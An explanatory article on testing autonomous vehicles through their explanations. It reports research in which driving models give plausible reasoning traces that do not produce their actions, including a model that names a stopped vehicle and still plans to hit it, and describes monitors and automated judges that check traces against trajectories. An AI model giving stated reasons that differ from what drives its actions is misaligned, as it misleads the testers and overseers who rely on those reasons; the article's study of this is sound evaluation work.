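# Explanation-based verification and testing of autonomous systems before deployment

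## What does it mean to test a system by its explanations?

Explanation-based testing examines an autonomous system's decisions and the reasons for them before release. An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts without a person choosing each action. Most of the research concerns self-driving cars, though engineers have tried related methods on aircraft, game-playing agents and clinical software.

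A self-driving car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. The car ahead is braking, and the self-driving car stops. A tester records a smooth halt with no collision or broken rule, and can then ask whether the car stopped for the pedestrian or for the car ahead. If it stopped for the pedestrian, it will probably do so again when there is no car ahead. If it only matched the brake lights in front, it could hit a pedestrian when there are no brake lights to match, and the test record would not show that risk.

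An outcome-based test scores only what the system does, such as whether it collides or breaks rules and how far it strays from an expert's path. An explanation-based test scores the reasons for a decision, whether the system gives them or an analyst finds them, and whether those reasons produced the decision. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as intelligible information presented in text, speech or pictures as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. The definition doesn't require the reason to be true. The paper also divides the people who want explanations into end-users, technical staff and regulators, with insurers counted among the regulators. A tester needs a correct explanation, even though a passenger may be content with one that makes sense.

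### Specifications, scenarios and loops

Engineers verify a safety-critical product by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether it is fit for its use. For example, a specification might require a car to stop short of the line whenever a pedestrian waits at a marked crosswalk. A tester verifies this by staging crosswalks and measuring where the car stops. To validate the car, the tester also has to consider the town where it will work, including its unmarked crossings and pedestrians who wave drivers through. A car can meet its whole specification and still be unfit for that town. Explanations are relevant to both verification and validation. A specification can name a reason ("yield to the pedestrian") as well as a movement, and a tester who knows what a car responds to has better grounds for predicting its behaviour on untested streets.

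The unit of testing is the scenario, which consists of a road layout, the vehicles and people on it, how they move over several seconds, and a criterion for passing. The crosswalk scene is one scenario, and testers can make dozens more from it by adding rain, replacing the adult with a child, or removing the car ahead.

A scenario can run in two modes. In open-loop testing the tester hands the system a recording and scores a single plan against what the human driver did next. The usual score is the average displacement error. For each time step the tester measures the distance between the planned position and the recorded one, then averages over the steps:

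ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖aₜ − aₜ*‖

where aₜ is the planned position at step t, aₜ* the recorded position and T the number of steps. In closed-loop testing the system acts, in simulation or on the road, and faces the consequences. The difference matters because each action changes what the cameras see next, so that errors compound, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, point out in their survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving systems. Among the results they collect, a model named DriveVLM planned paths that lay on average 0.40 metres from the human driver's in open loop. A model named ORION reached a success rate of 54.62 per cent in closed loop. The two figures come from different benchmarks and do not rank the models, but they do show how differently the modes measure driving. A plan that ends 40 centimetres from the human's looks excellent as an average,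 and at a crosswalk it may put the bumper over the line.

Both scores are based on outcomes. A tester can examine reasons in either mode, and the findings may become part of an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Where a reason comes from

Some systems write down their reasons in a reasoning trace, which is text about the scene and the intended manoeuvre that the model produces before or alongside its action, for example "Pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk, so stop and yield." Anyone can read the trace, and a tester can compare it with the camera image in seconds.

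If a system doesn't write its own explanations, an analyst can compute one from outside the finished model. This is called a post-hoc explanation. The best-known kind is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. Another kind comes from editing the input and seeing how the output changes. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reproduces a case in which researchers erased a pedestrian from a street image and the model's command changed from "Stop" to "Go". The change shows that the model had issued "Stop" because of the pedestrian.

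Some systems have decision logic that a person can read directly, such as a list of rules or a small decision tree. If a rule tells the car to brake when a person stands within two metres of a crosswalk, the tester can check whether that rule fired, and the explanation is the decision procedure itself. Older driving software was easier to inspect in this way because its modular design keeps perception, planning and control in separate components, so an engineer can trace an error to one of them. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a newer end-to-end design that maps sensor data to control commands in a single learned model, which improves performance but loses much of that traceability. Readable rules also have limits, because a neural network usually detects the person and the rule does not explain how.

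### Models that write before they steer

The recent research focuses on driving VLAs, which are vision-language-action models that take camera images and produce both text and a trajectory. The trajectory is the vehicle's planned path over the next few seconds, given as a series of positions.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model. Software converts images from several cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason takes in these tokens and generates a reasoning trace, then more tokens that encode a trajectory. A second network, the action expert, converts the encoded trajectory into acceleration and curvature values for each tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion turn these values into 64 waypoints, each with a position and a heading, that form a path a car can physically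 follow. NVIDIA reports that the whole process takes 99 milliseconds.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write the general procedure as two draws. Let x stand for the camera frames, the car's recent motion and any text supplied as input. The model draws a reasoning trace c, and then a trajectory a:

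c ~ p(c | x), a ~ p(a | c, x)

The second expression includes x because the model still has the images when it plans its trajectory. The trajectory may therefore depend on the text, on the images directly, or on both. A model whose trajectory does not depend on the text at all would still fit the formula. Designs differ in how they connect the text to the trajectory. AutoVLA generates its trajectory as a continuation of the token sequence that contains its text, whereas ORION's planner works from an internal vector and not from the written words.

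The training data for *Alpamayo-R1* contains a version of the crosswalk question. NVIDIA's annotators choose at most one decision about speed, from a list of seven, and at most one about steering, from a list of eight. "Yield" and "lead obstacle following" are separate entries on the speed list, and the definition of following excludes yielding to anyone other than the vehicle in front. Annotators labeling the crosswalk scene may note both the pedestrian and the braking car as causes, but they must choose one speed decision, and no entry on the list describes a human driver who braked for both.

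### Plausible and faithful explanations

A plausible explanation is one that a human reader finds convincing, whether or not it is true of the system. A faithful explanation names what in fact produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language software and called it dangerous to conflate the two. Suppose that the car at the crosswalk responds only to the brake lights ahead. Two explanations of its stop might then read:

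- "I stopped because a pedestrian is waiting." This is plausible: a passenger would accept it at once, and it is false.
- "I stopped because the car ahead braked." This is faithful: it names the real cause, and a tester should fail the car for it.

Faithfulness, then, is no mark of good driving. It is what lets a tester find the bad driving.

Reading the two sentences will not reveal which is true, so the tester needs an intervention, which means changing one thing, such as an object in the image or a sentence in the trace, while holding the rest fixed, to see what follows. In the crosswalk example, either cause is enough for a stop. If the tester erases the pedestrian, any competent car still stops behind the braking one, and the tester learns little. Erasing the braking car and leaving the pedestrian is more informative, because the car will stop if it responds to pedestrians and drive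 on if it responds only to brake lights.

In that case, brake lights would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason the action is right. Human drivers brake for pedestrians, so recordings of human driving will often show a correct stop along with brake lights ahead. A network that learns by imitating those recordings can score well by relying on either the pedestrian or the brake lights.

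Two other properties are easier to check than faithfulness. Grounding means that an explanation's description of the scene matches what is there. Reasoning-action consistency means that the manoeuvre a system states matches the one it plans or carries out. The false sentence about the pedestrian has both properties, since there is a pedestrian and the car stopped as announced. Under the formal definitions in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), a faithful model passes every check of this kind, given a perfect judge, but a model can also pass them all while computing its action without using the text. In the paper's example, a tree has fallen across the lane, and a model outputs the reasoning that the next lane is clear and the centre line dashed, then changes lane. For that reasoning to be faithful, the same model must carry straight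 on once the tree is gone.

Foutter and colleagues also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Writing a trace may help a model drive better even if the trace poorly describes how the model chose its path. Better scores after adding text are therefore weak evidence that the text is true.

### From human commentary to reasoning models

Work on driving networks that explain their actions in sentences goes back to *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, by Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018). They built the BDD-X dataset from 6,984 dashboard-camera videos, which contain more than 77 hours of human driving. Paid annotators who knew US traffic rules watched each clip as if they were driving instructors, then typed what the driver did and, separately, why. The researchers trained one network to control speed and direction and a second to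 write the explanations, and they encouraged the second to use the same image regions as the first. They wanted what they called introspective explanations, which are based on the controller's internal state, rather than rationalizations, which justify an output after the fact. They acknowledged that the annotators were observers guessing at a driver's reasons, and that nobody could supply the network's true reasons. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of driving explanations, still describes BDD-X as a benchmark dataset for the field.

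For its LINGO-1 model, announced in September 2023, the British driving-software developer Wayve had expert drivers comment aloud as they drove. A driver might mention slowing down for a merging car, according to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*, and Wayve set protocols to keep the commentary uniform. Users could ask the model questions such as "Why did you slow down?" Its successor, LINGO-2, combined language with control of the car. Wood (2024), in *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2*, reported that it was the first vision-language-action model to be tested on public roads.

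Many reasoning driving models appeared in 2025 and 2026. Tang and colleagues find that publication sped up after 2025 and that language-based methods still dominate. Labelling has also become stricter. NVIDIA found that annotators who saw a whole clip cited events that had not yet happened at the moment of decision, so its procedure for *Alpamayo-R1* allows only causes visible up to that moment. But the reasons in all these datasets come from outside the network. BDD-X contains observers' guesses, Wayve's recordings contain drivers' explanations of their own actions, and NVIDIA's labels are reconstructions by people and labelling software. A network trained on these reasons learns what a good reason sounds like, but it may not learn to act on that reason.

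Researchers hope that explanations will let someone check a system's reasons before an accident happens. According to NVIDIA, the advantages of reasoning in text include readable rationales and safety cross-checks while the car is running. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a case where a stated reason would have helped. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read it as 85 and accelerated. If the car had announced "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", a person on board could have understood the error and stepped in. A tester who saw the same sentence before release could have sent the car back to be fixed.

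The worry is that a system can just as easily give a reason that played no part in its decision. Tang and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalization and consider it the core risk for models that describe the scene in words while a separate planner produces the action. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, because legal consequences can depend on it. Some evidence already supports this worry for driving, since Manalu and colleagues found only a weak link between text and trajectory in the four driving VLAs they examined.

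## What do tests of outcomes miss?

Running more scenarios makes a clean record more convincing, but even a long clean record proves little, as a short calculation shows. A tester might still prefer more scenarios to examining a system's stated reasons, because a stated reason can be false and a record of whether a car stopped needs no interpretation.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester draws n scenarios independently and at random from the traffic that the car will meet, and the car passes every one. If the car fails a fraction p of all such scenarios, a clean record has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 per cent:

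(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 scenarios without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails at most 1 scenario in 1,000, but needs more scenarios to claim a lower failure rate or higher confidence.

Showing that autonomous cars cause no more deaths than human drivers takes an impractical amount of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied the same formula to miles. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover them. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human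 drivers, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years, for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles at the time. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

Simulated scenarios cost much less than road miles, but the bound they give on the failure rate holds only for the mix of scenarios the tester drew from. A thousand tests at staged crosswalks, for example, bound the failure rate only at staged crosswalks. To make a claim about the road, the tester needs scenarios that cover every kind of situation in the car's operating domain, weighted by how often each occurs there. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that studies estimating failure rates typically model specific scenarios rather than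 the whole domain.

Testers can drive fewer miles if they start from other evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) sets out a Bayesian version of the calculation. Before road testing begins, the tester assigns a probability θ to the claim that the car meets its reliability goal, then updates it with the miles driven and the failures observed. The paper suggests simulation or verification of the safety subsystems as sources for θ. Evidence about the reasons for a car's decisions could in principle be another source.

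### Two policies, one test record

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its action from what it observes. At the crosswalk, one policy might yield to pedestrians while another copies the car ahead. The two behave differently when a pedestrian appears and there is no car ahead. If the test set contains no such scene, the results won't show which policy the system follows, and adding more scenes like those already in the set won't help. Statisticians call this a problem of identification.

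Now suppose that the test set is a fair sample of traffic, and that a pedestrian appears alone in 1 of every 2,000 scenarios. The copying policy fails each time. The probability that 3,000 random tests include no such scenario is

(1 − 1/2000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

The tester therefore has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing no failures from a car that never yields to a lone pedestrian. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 6,000 tests. The 3/n bound is still correct, since 3,000 clean tests support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 and the true rate is half that. But the tester can't tell from the rate what kind of fault the car has. If the same car is used in a town where people cross alone in 1 of every 50 scenarios, it will fail forty times as often.

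A tester can expose the fault in a single test by erasing the lead car from a test scene that the autonomous car has already passed. Because the tester chose the scene deliberately, the result doesn't show how often the fault would matter in traffic. The tester must also have suspected that the lead car was involved, and a street scene contains many other things that could be removed.

A pass can also be uninformative because the test was too easy. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that approaches a green light at a speed that lets it through without slowing. A careful car and a reckless one will behave identically in this test. They argue that a good test forces the car to change its behavior. They also warn against assuming that a car that passes a hard test will pass an easier one. Most of the eight open autopilots they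 tested did not show the consistency that this assumption requires.

### Imitation and its shortcuts

Researchers have found real policies of the copying kind, most often in systems that learn by imitating recordings of an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake whenever the light is on, and it will match the recordings well because the light and the braking always occur together in them. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the network has no signal to start braking. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to learn from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

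To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations of video games, including Pong. One network in each pair received the ordinary screen images. The other received the same images with a small symbol added to show the player's previous action. In Pong, the network given the symbol was better at predicting the player's actions in recordings it had not trained on, but it scored fewer points when it played.

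They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment inside the game Grand Theft Auto V. In an open-loop test, a network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded actions better than one that didn't. But when the two networks drove, the first covered little more than half the distance the second did and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the counts varied widely.

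Recordings cannot in general show which features cause the expert's actions. With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. In the 2019 paper, the researchers trained a single network that could act on any of these sets, then chose among the sets by intervention. They either asked an expert what to do in the states where the candidate policies differed most, or ran the policies and compared their rewards.

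Later work addressed particular versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat the previous action. Its method learns from recordings alone, whereas de Haan and colleagues needed access to the environment or to an expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where humans looked to steer a network away from irrelevant cues.

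### Planners that barely need their cameras

The easiest shortcut for a driving planner is to rely on the car's own speed. A car that has been going straight at 30 miles per hour will probably be doing the same a second later, whatever the cameras show. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner that used no cameras. Its input was 21 numbers that described the car's recent positions, velocity and acceleration, along with a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. On nuScenes, a standard dataset of about 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, its planned positions were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison.

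Zhai and colleagues called their planner an impractical toy that could not drive on a real road. Its collision rate was only slightly higher than VAD's (0.19 per cent against 0.14), a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traced the result partly to the data, 73.9 per cent of which is driving straight ahead. The researchers then checked whether VAD, which has cameras, relied on them. When they replaced every image with a blank one, VAD stopped detecting objects but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd. VAD's good score therefore came largely from the same source as the toy's.

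Vision-language models have a similar weakness. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers gave such models road images and a false figure for the car's own speed. The models scored below a random baseline on questions about the car's motion, so they were evidently not checking the figure against the images. Even when the figure was correct, their estimates of another vehicle's speed followed the car's own speed more closely than the other vehicle's actual speed.

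### Pong without the opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Researchers had used the game to benchmark learning agents for about a decade, and trained agents scored well. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes an agent that computes named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and passes them to a decision tree that a person can read. The tree for Pong relied on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

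This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable cue.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Their own agent fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks, even though heat maps for those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use, the agent learned to play whether the opponent was visible or not. The researchers had learned what to hide by reading the tree, after years of high scores had failed to reveal it.

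### A model that represents the obstacle and hits it

The most detailed study of this kind on a driving VLA is *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, October 2026). It examined NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, from the same family as Alpamayo-R1, and measured "footprint intrusion", the share of planned paths on which the car's outline would overlap an obstacle's.

They began with real recordings and selected 273 moments when the car was moving and a stationary object was 8 to 45 metres ahead in its corridor. The model's paths intruded on the object in 2.50 per cent of samples. But most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and the car did not need to brake for any of them.

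Next they built hazards in CARLA, a driving simulator, and paired each scene with one that was identical but for the obstacle. With a stationary obstacle in the lane 8 to 30 metres ahead, intrusion was 58.1 per cent across 144 scenes and 65.0 per cent at six additional sites.

These scores were open-loop, but the model also failed to correct itself when it could replan as the obstacle got closer. In reconstructions of real streets, the researchers placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and let the model replan as it drove. Front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, even though gentle braking would have been enough to avoid the vehicle. In a stricter version, a car already in the scene stopped at a point on its own recorded route. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid that car, it slowed by about 2 metres per second and hit the car in 13.

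Logged data contain few situations that could reveal this fault, because human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle in their lane at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in nuScenes that show this.

### Would a better outcome test have been enough?

Footprint intrusion and collisions are outcomes. Testers could see the model hit a car without an explanation of its decisions, although they had to place a car in its path. Better outcome tests also catch some of the older shortcuts. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares planners on more varied scenes than those in nuScenes, and the camera-free planner of Zhai and colleagues had the largest open-loop error and the worst closed-loop driving. Li and colleagues counted how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road. Their own camera-free planner did so in 2.93 per cent of cases, against 1.59 per cent for UniAD, a camera-based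 planner. A well-designed outcome test can therefore detect faults as well as an explanation can, or better.

A test still needs a good measure. When Cercola and colleagues gave another driving model, VaVAM, a single repeated frame instead of a video, its intrusion rate dropped to zero, but only because its planned paths had become too short to reach the obstacle.

A tester who relied on Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning traces would probably have wrongly passed the model, because the traces often named the obstacle. In one experiment, the researchers placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to broadside across it. The share of traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4 per cent to 99.0 per cent, but the distance that the model planned to travel barely changed, increasing by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle alters the image as well as the text, which confounds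 the comparison, and the researchers treat it as supporting evidence. At 8 metres the model already planned to brake almost to a halt in most cases, which may also have left little for the text to change. But when the researchers swapped traces between ordinary driving clips, the plan moved less than it did under any other change they tried.

Senna, a model that outputs driving decisions in words, behaved similarly. It chose to slow or stop in 12 per cent of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle ahead, even though it often described the vehicle.

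### Why the model failed

A collision count does not show why a car failed to stop. Cercola and colleagues distinguish three possible causes. The model may not have registered the obstacle. It may have registered the obstacle but have a planner that can't produce a safe stop. Or it may have registered the obstacle and be able to plan a safe stop, but the information about the obstacle has too little influence on the plan.

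To check whether the model had registered the obstacle, researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal values as input. The probe used the model's representation of the camera images to tell scenes with an obstacle from matching scenes without one. It scored 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet every scene in the set with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away still led to an intrusion. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

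To find out whether the planner could stop at all, they nudged its path towards a halt short of the obstacle at each step of generation, using the obstacle's exact position from the simulator. They did not change the model's weights or its other inputs. Intrusion fell from 58.1 per cent to 14.5 per cent, and collisions in the 24 closed-loop scenes fell from 13 to none, which showed that the planner could stop when guided to do so. All the remaining intrusions involved obstacles at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop, so about a quarter of the original intrusions were probably unavoidable.

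The distance that the model planned to cover depended mainly on the record of the car's own recent motion. In the real recordings, that distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the obstacle. Removing the motion history shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about twelve in a second set of clips, which showed roadworks, dense crowds and other unusual events. The cameras had much more influence on steering.

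The distinction matters because each cause needs a different repair. If the model had not registered the obstacle, its developers would have had to improve its perception, and if the planner had been unable to stop, they would have had to retrain it. Here, correcting the finished model was enough, at least in simulation, since all of the study's hazards were simulated. The diagnosis also lets testers predict failures in scenes they haven't staged, because a plan that follows the car's speed will be slow to respond to any stationary object in the lane.

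The researchers tried estimating the obstacle's position from the model's own representation instead of using the exact position from the simulator. This cut intrusion from 65.0 per cent to 11.7 per cent at the six further sites, but the method did not carry over to the reconstructed streets. Even after the researchers refitted the estimator there, it was better at distinguishing a vehicle from an empty road than a stopped vehicle from a moving one.

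## Does the stated reason fit the scene and the action?

Alpamayo-1.5 often named the stopped vehicle that it was about to hit. A tester can catch a mismatch like that by comparing the trace with the camera image and then with the planned path, without blanking a camera or steering the planner. These checks need only a log of the model's inputs and outputs, so a tester can run them on scenarios that a developer has already tested. They can show that the stated reason is false or that the planned path differs from the stated action, but they can't show that the reason produced the action.

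### Judging the trace first

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, worked out a procedure for this and tried it on Alpamayo 1.5. It runs as follows:

1. Run the model through a scene and record its reasoning trace and its trajectory from the same moment as a pair.
2. Hide the trajectory. Compare the trace with the camera frames that the model received, and decide whether it is a sound description of what the car should do.
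3. Set aside the pairs whose trace fails.
4. Reveal the remaining trajectories and decide whether each one carries out the manoeuvre in its trace.

The order matters because an annotator who has already seen a good path may judge its trace too leniently. A wrong trace also makes the comparison in step 4 hard to interpret, since a path that departs from a bad instruction may be the safer one.

For step 2, a trace counts as reliable only if it meets three conditions:

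Reliable(c, o) = G(c, o) ∧ S(m(c), o) ∧ L(c, o)

Here c is the trace, o is what the model has observed, m(c) is the manoeuvre that the trace states, and ∧ means "and".

- G is grounding, applied strictly. A stated reason fails if the camera frames contradict it, and also if nobody could verify it from them, for example that the car ahead is slower when the frames don't show its relative speed.
- S is the safety of the stated manoeuvre. Carrying it out must not create a visible hazard or break a traffic rule. This condition applies to the words, whatever the trajectory does.
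- L is logical coherence. The facts must plausibly lead to the manoeuvre. A trace fails if it proposes to yield to a merging vehicle by moving into the lane which that vehicle occupies.

A trace that lists true but irrelevant facts would pass a check for grounding alone. When a pedestrian steps out, "The lane markings are dashed, so keep the current speed" may describe the road accurately, but the trace fails on safety.

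### Which traces hold up

Yu and colleagues applied the rule to DriveAlignBench, their set of 150 pairs that Alpamayo 1.5 produced while driving through simulated reconstructions of real streets. The annotators judged 100 of the traces reliable. Of the 50 that failed, 43 had a grounding error, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were illogical; some had more than one of these faults. One trace with a grounding error proposed keeping distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but the only nearby vehicle was in the next lane. One of the unsafe traces proposed nudging left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposing lane.

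The annotators accepted traces about routine driving most often. They accepted 61 of 75 that involved keeping the lane and 40 of 52 that involved following a vehicle, but only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 10 accelerations to overtake. They accepted 3 of 8 traces about yielding, the manoeuvre that the crosswalk scene calls for, but eight traces are too few to support much of a conclusion. The weak categories require the model to work out where a lane leads or whether a gap is open, which is harder than noticing a truck in front.

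The researchers chose the pairs for variety, so a third of the traces failing here doesn't mean a third would fail in ordinary traffic. They also double-checked few of the labels. Two of them practised on 20 pairs. One then labelled the rest, and the other independently relabelled 10 and agreed on 9. When the team later collected harder scenes, a second annotator agreed with only 13 of 19 "reliable" labels. A developer who used the rule to pass or fail a product would need more annotators and a way to settle their disagreements.

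### Comparing words with coordinates

A trajectory is inconsistent with its trace if it contradicts the stated manoeuvre, omits it or materially departs from it. Examples include a car only slowing when the trace states a full stop, or staying in its lane when the trace states a lane change. Annotators found the trajectory consistent for 74 of the 100 reliable traces and inconsistent for 26.

A person can make this comparison by looking at the path drawn on a map of the scene. The comparison is harder for software, partly because a model can describe the same manoeuvre as moving over, merging right or positioning for a turn. The larger problem is that most manoeuvres make sense only in relation to the road. The trajectory is a list of positions and headings, which isn't enough to show whether the vehicle keeps its lane.

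A bend in the road shows why this matters. A car that follows a bend of radius R for a distance s ends up roughly s²/2R to the side of the line it was pointing along at the start. Alpamayo 1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead. At 10 metres per second, on a gentle bend with a radius of 300 metres, the sideways distance is

64² / (2 × 300) ≈ 6.8 metres

That is about two lane widths, although the car never left its lane. Someone looking only at the coordinates could mistake it for a lane change.

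Yu and colleagues describe a case from their data. The planned action in the trace was a nudge to the left to avoid a trash bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the planned nudge.

### Automated judges

The researchers first automated the comparison with a rule-based matcher. It converts the trace into standard labels using a dictionary of 200 phrases, and the trajectory into the same labels using thresholds on speed, acceleration and curvature. A pair passes if every stated manoeuvre appears in the trajectory in the same order.

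They also prompted four AI models to judge each pair on a scale from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement), and counted scores of 1 and 2 as inconsistent. In one condition, each judge received the car's position, speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds. In the other, it also received the car's distance from the centre of its lane, which the researchers computed from a detailed map.

The usual measure for such a judge is F1, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of inconsistent pairs that set off an alarm:

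F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude Opus 5.5 with lane data raised 25 alarms and correctly flagged 21 of the 26 inconsistent pairs, giving a precision of 0.84, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.82. The false alarms in the table are out of 74 consistent pairs.

| Judge | F1 without lane data | F1 with lane data | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (small, open) | 0.58 | 0.71 | 28 | 16 |
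| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (large, open) | 0.62 | 0.78 | 16 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (proprietary) | 0.61 | 0.82 | 15 | 4 |
| Jev 1.14 (outputs probabilities, not text) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 28 | 22 |

Lane data helped every judge, mostly by removing false alarms on curved roads. It also mattered more than the judge's size, since the small Qwen model with lane data beat Opus 5.5 without it. An earlier version of the study, using GPT-5.5, found a similar gap (0.75 versus 0.62).

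The rule-based matcher had an F1 score of 0.38, lower than the 0.41 a judge would get by flagging all 100 pairs as inconsistent without reading them (precision 0.26, recall 1). It missed 17 of the 26 inconsistent pairs. NVIDIA used a procedure of this kind to reward consistency during training. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward of 1 when rules find that the trace and trajectory agree on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The matcher is a reconstruction from that description and may differ from the original. If it is close, training could have rewarded many plans that a person would call inconsistent.

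Even with lane data, the judges made mistakes. Some were too literal, as when Qwen rejected "stop" for a nearly stationary car because it was moving at a few centimetres per second. Others arose because the judges had no data on other vehicles and could only infer from the car's own acceleration whether it was keeping its distance from the one in front.

Yu and colleagues designed the judges to run in a moving car, where most of them are too slow. The car makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and DeepSeek's model took almost four seconds to check one. A tester working before release doesn't need answers that fast, and can also set a stricter threshold and have people review the flagged pairs. If scores of 3 also count as inconsistent, Opus 5.5 with lane data flags about 42 of the 100 pairs for review, including 25 of the 26 inconsistent ones. The researchers tried the thresholds on the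 same pairs they used for scoring, so results on a new set could be worse.

### The checks as a release test

Suppose that a developer approves a plan only if its trace is reliable and its trajectory is consistent with the trace. The annotators also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car followed it. Their counts for the whole set show how this test would perform:

| Result of the checks | Unsafe trajectories | Safe trajectories |
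|---|---|---|
| Rejected: unreliable trace | 8 | 42 |
| Rejected: reliable trace, inconsistent trajectory | 7 | 19 |
| Approved | 2 | 72 |

Only 74 of the 150 pairs pass both checks. Among these, 3 per cent of the trajectories are unsafe, compared with 11 per cent in the whole set, but the checks also reject 61 of the 133 safe trajectories.

The consistency check is better than the reliability check at picking out unsafe plans. Among the plans with reliable traces, it rejects 26, including 7 of the 9 with unsafe trajectories, while rejecting 26 at random would catch two or three. The other 19 plans it rejects are safe. The reliability check rejects 50 plans, including 8 of the 17 unsafe ones, while chance would catch about six. A false reason is therefore only weak evidence of a dangerous path in this set, although a developer might still want to know that a third of the stated reasons fail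 the check.

Because the sample is small (7 caught out of 9), the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true catch rate is wide, from about 40 to 97 per cent. For most pairs, the same person also labelled both consistency and safety. Annotators were told to judge safety independently of the trace, but one who has just noticed an inconsistency may look harder for a hazard.

The two unsafe plans that the test approved matched their traces. In a second set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, all with reliable traces, 5 were also consistent with their traces. One likely explanation is that a trace names a manoeuvre but not how much of it the situation requires. In the simulations by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 often slowed too little to avoid the stopped car. Such a plan would still be consistent with a trace that reads "slow down".

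For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran two simple safety monitors that do not use the trace. One raises an alarm when another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, with 33 false alarms. The other, which detects unusual camera images, flagged at most 3. The judges with lane data flagged 7, with 18 to 38 false alarms. The researchers caution that a stronger monitor might do better without reading any text.

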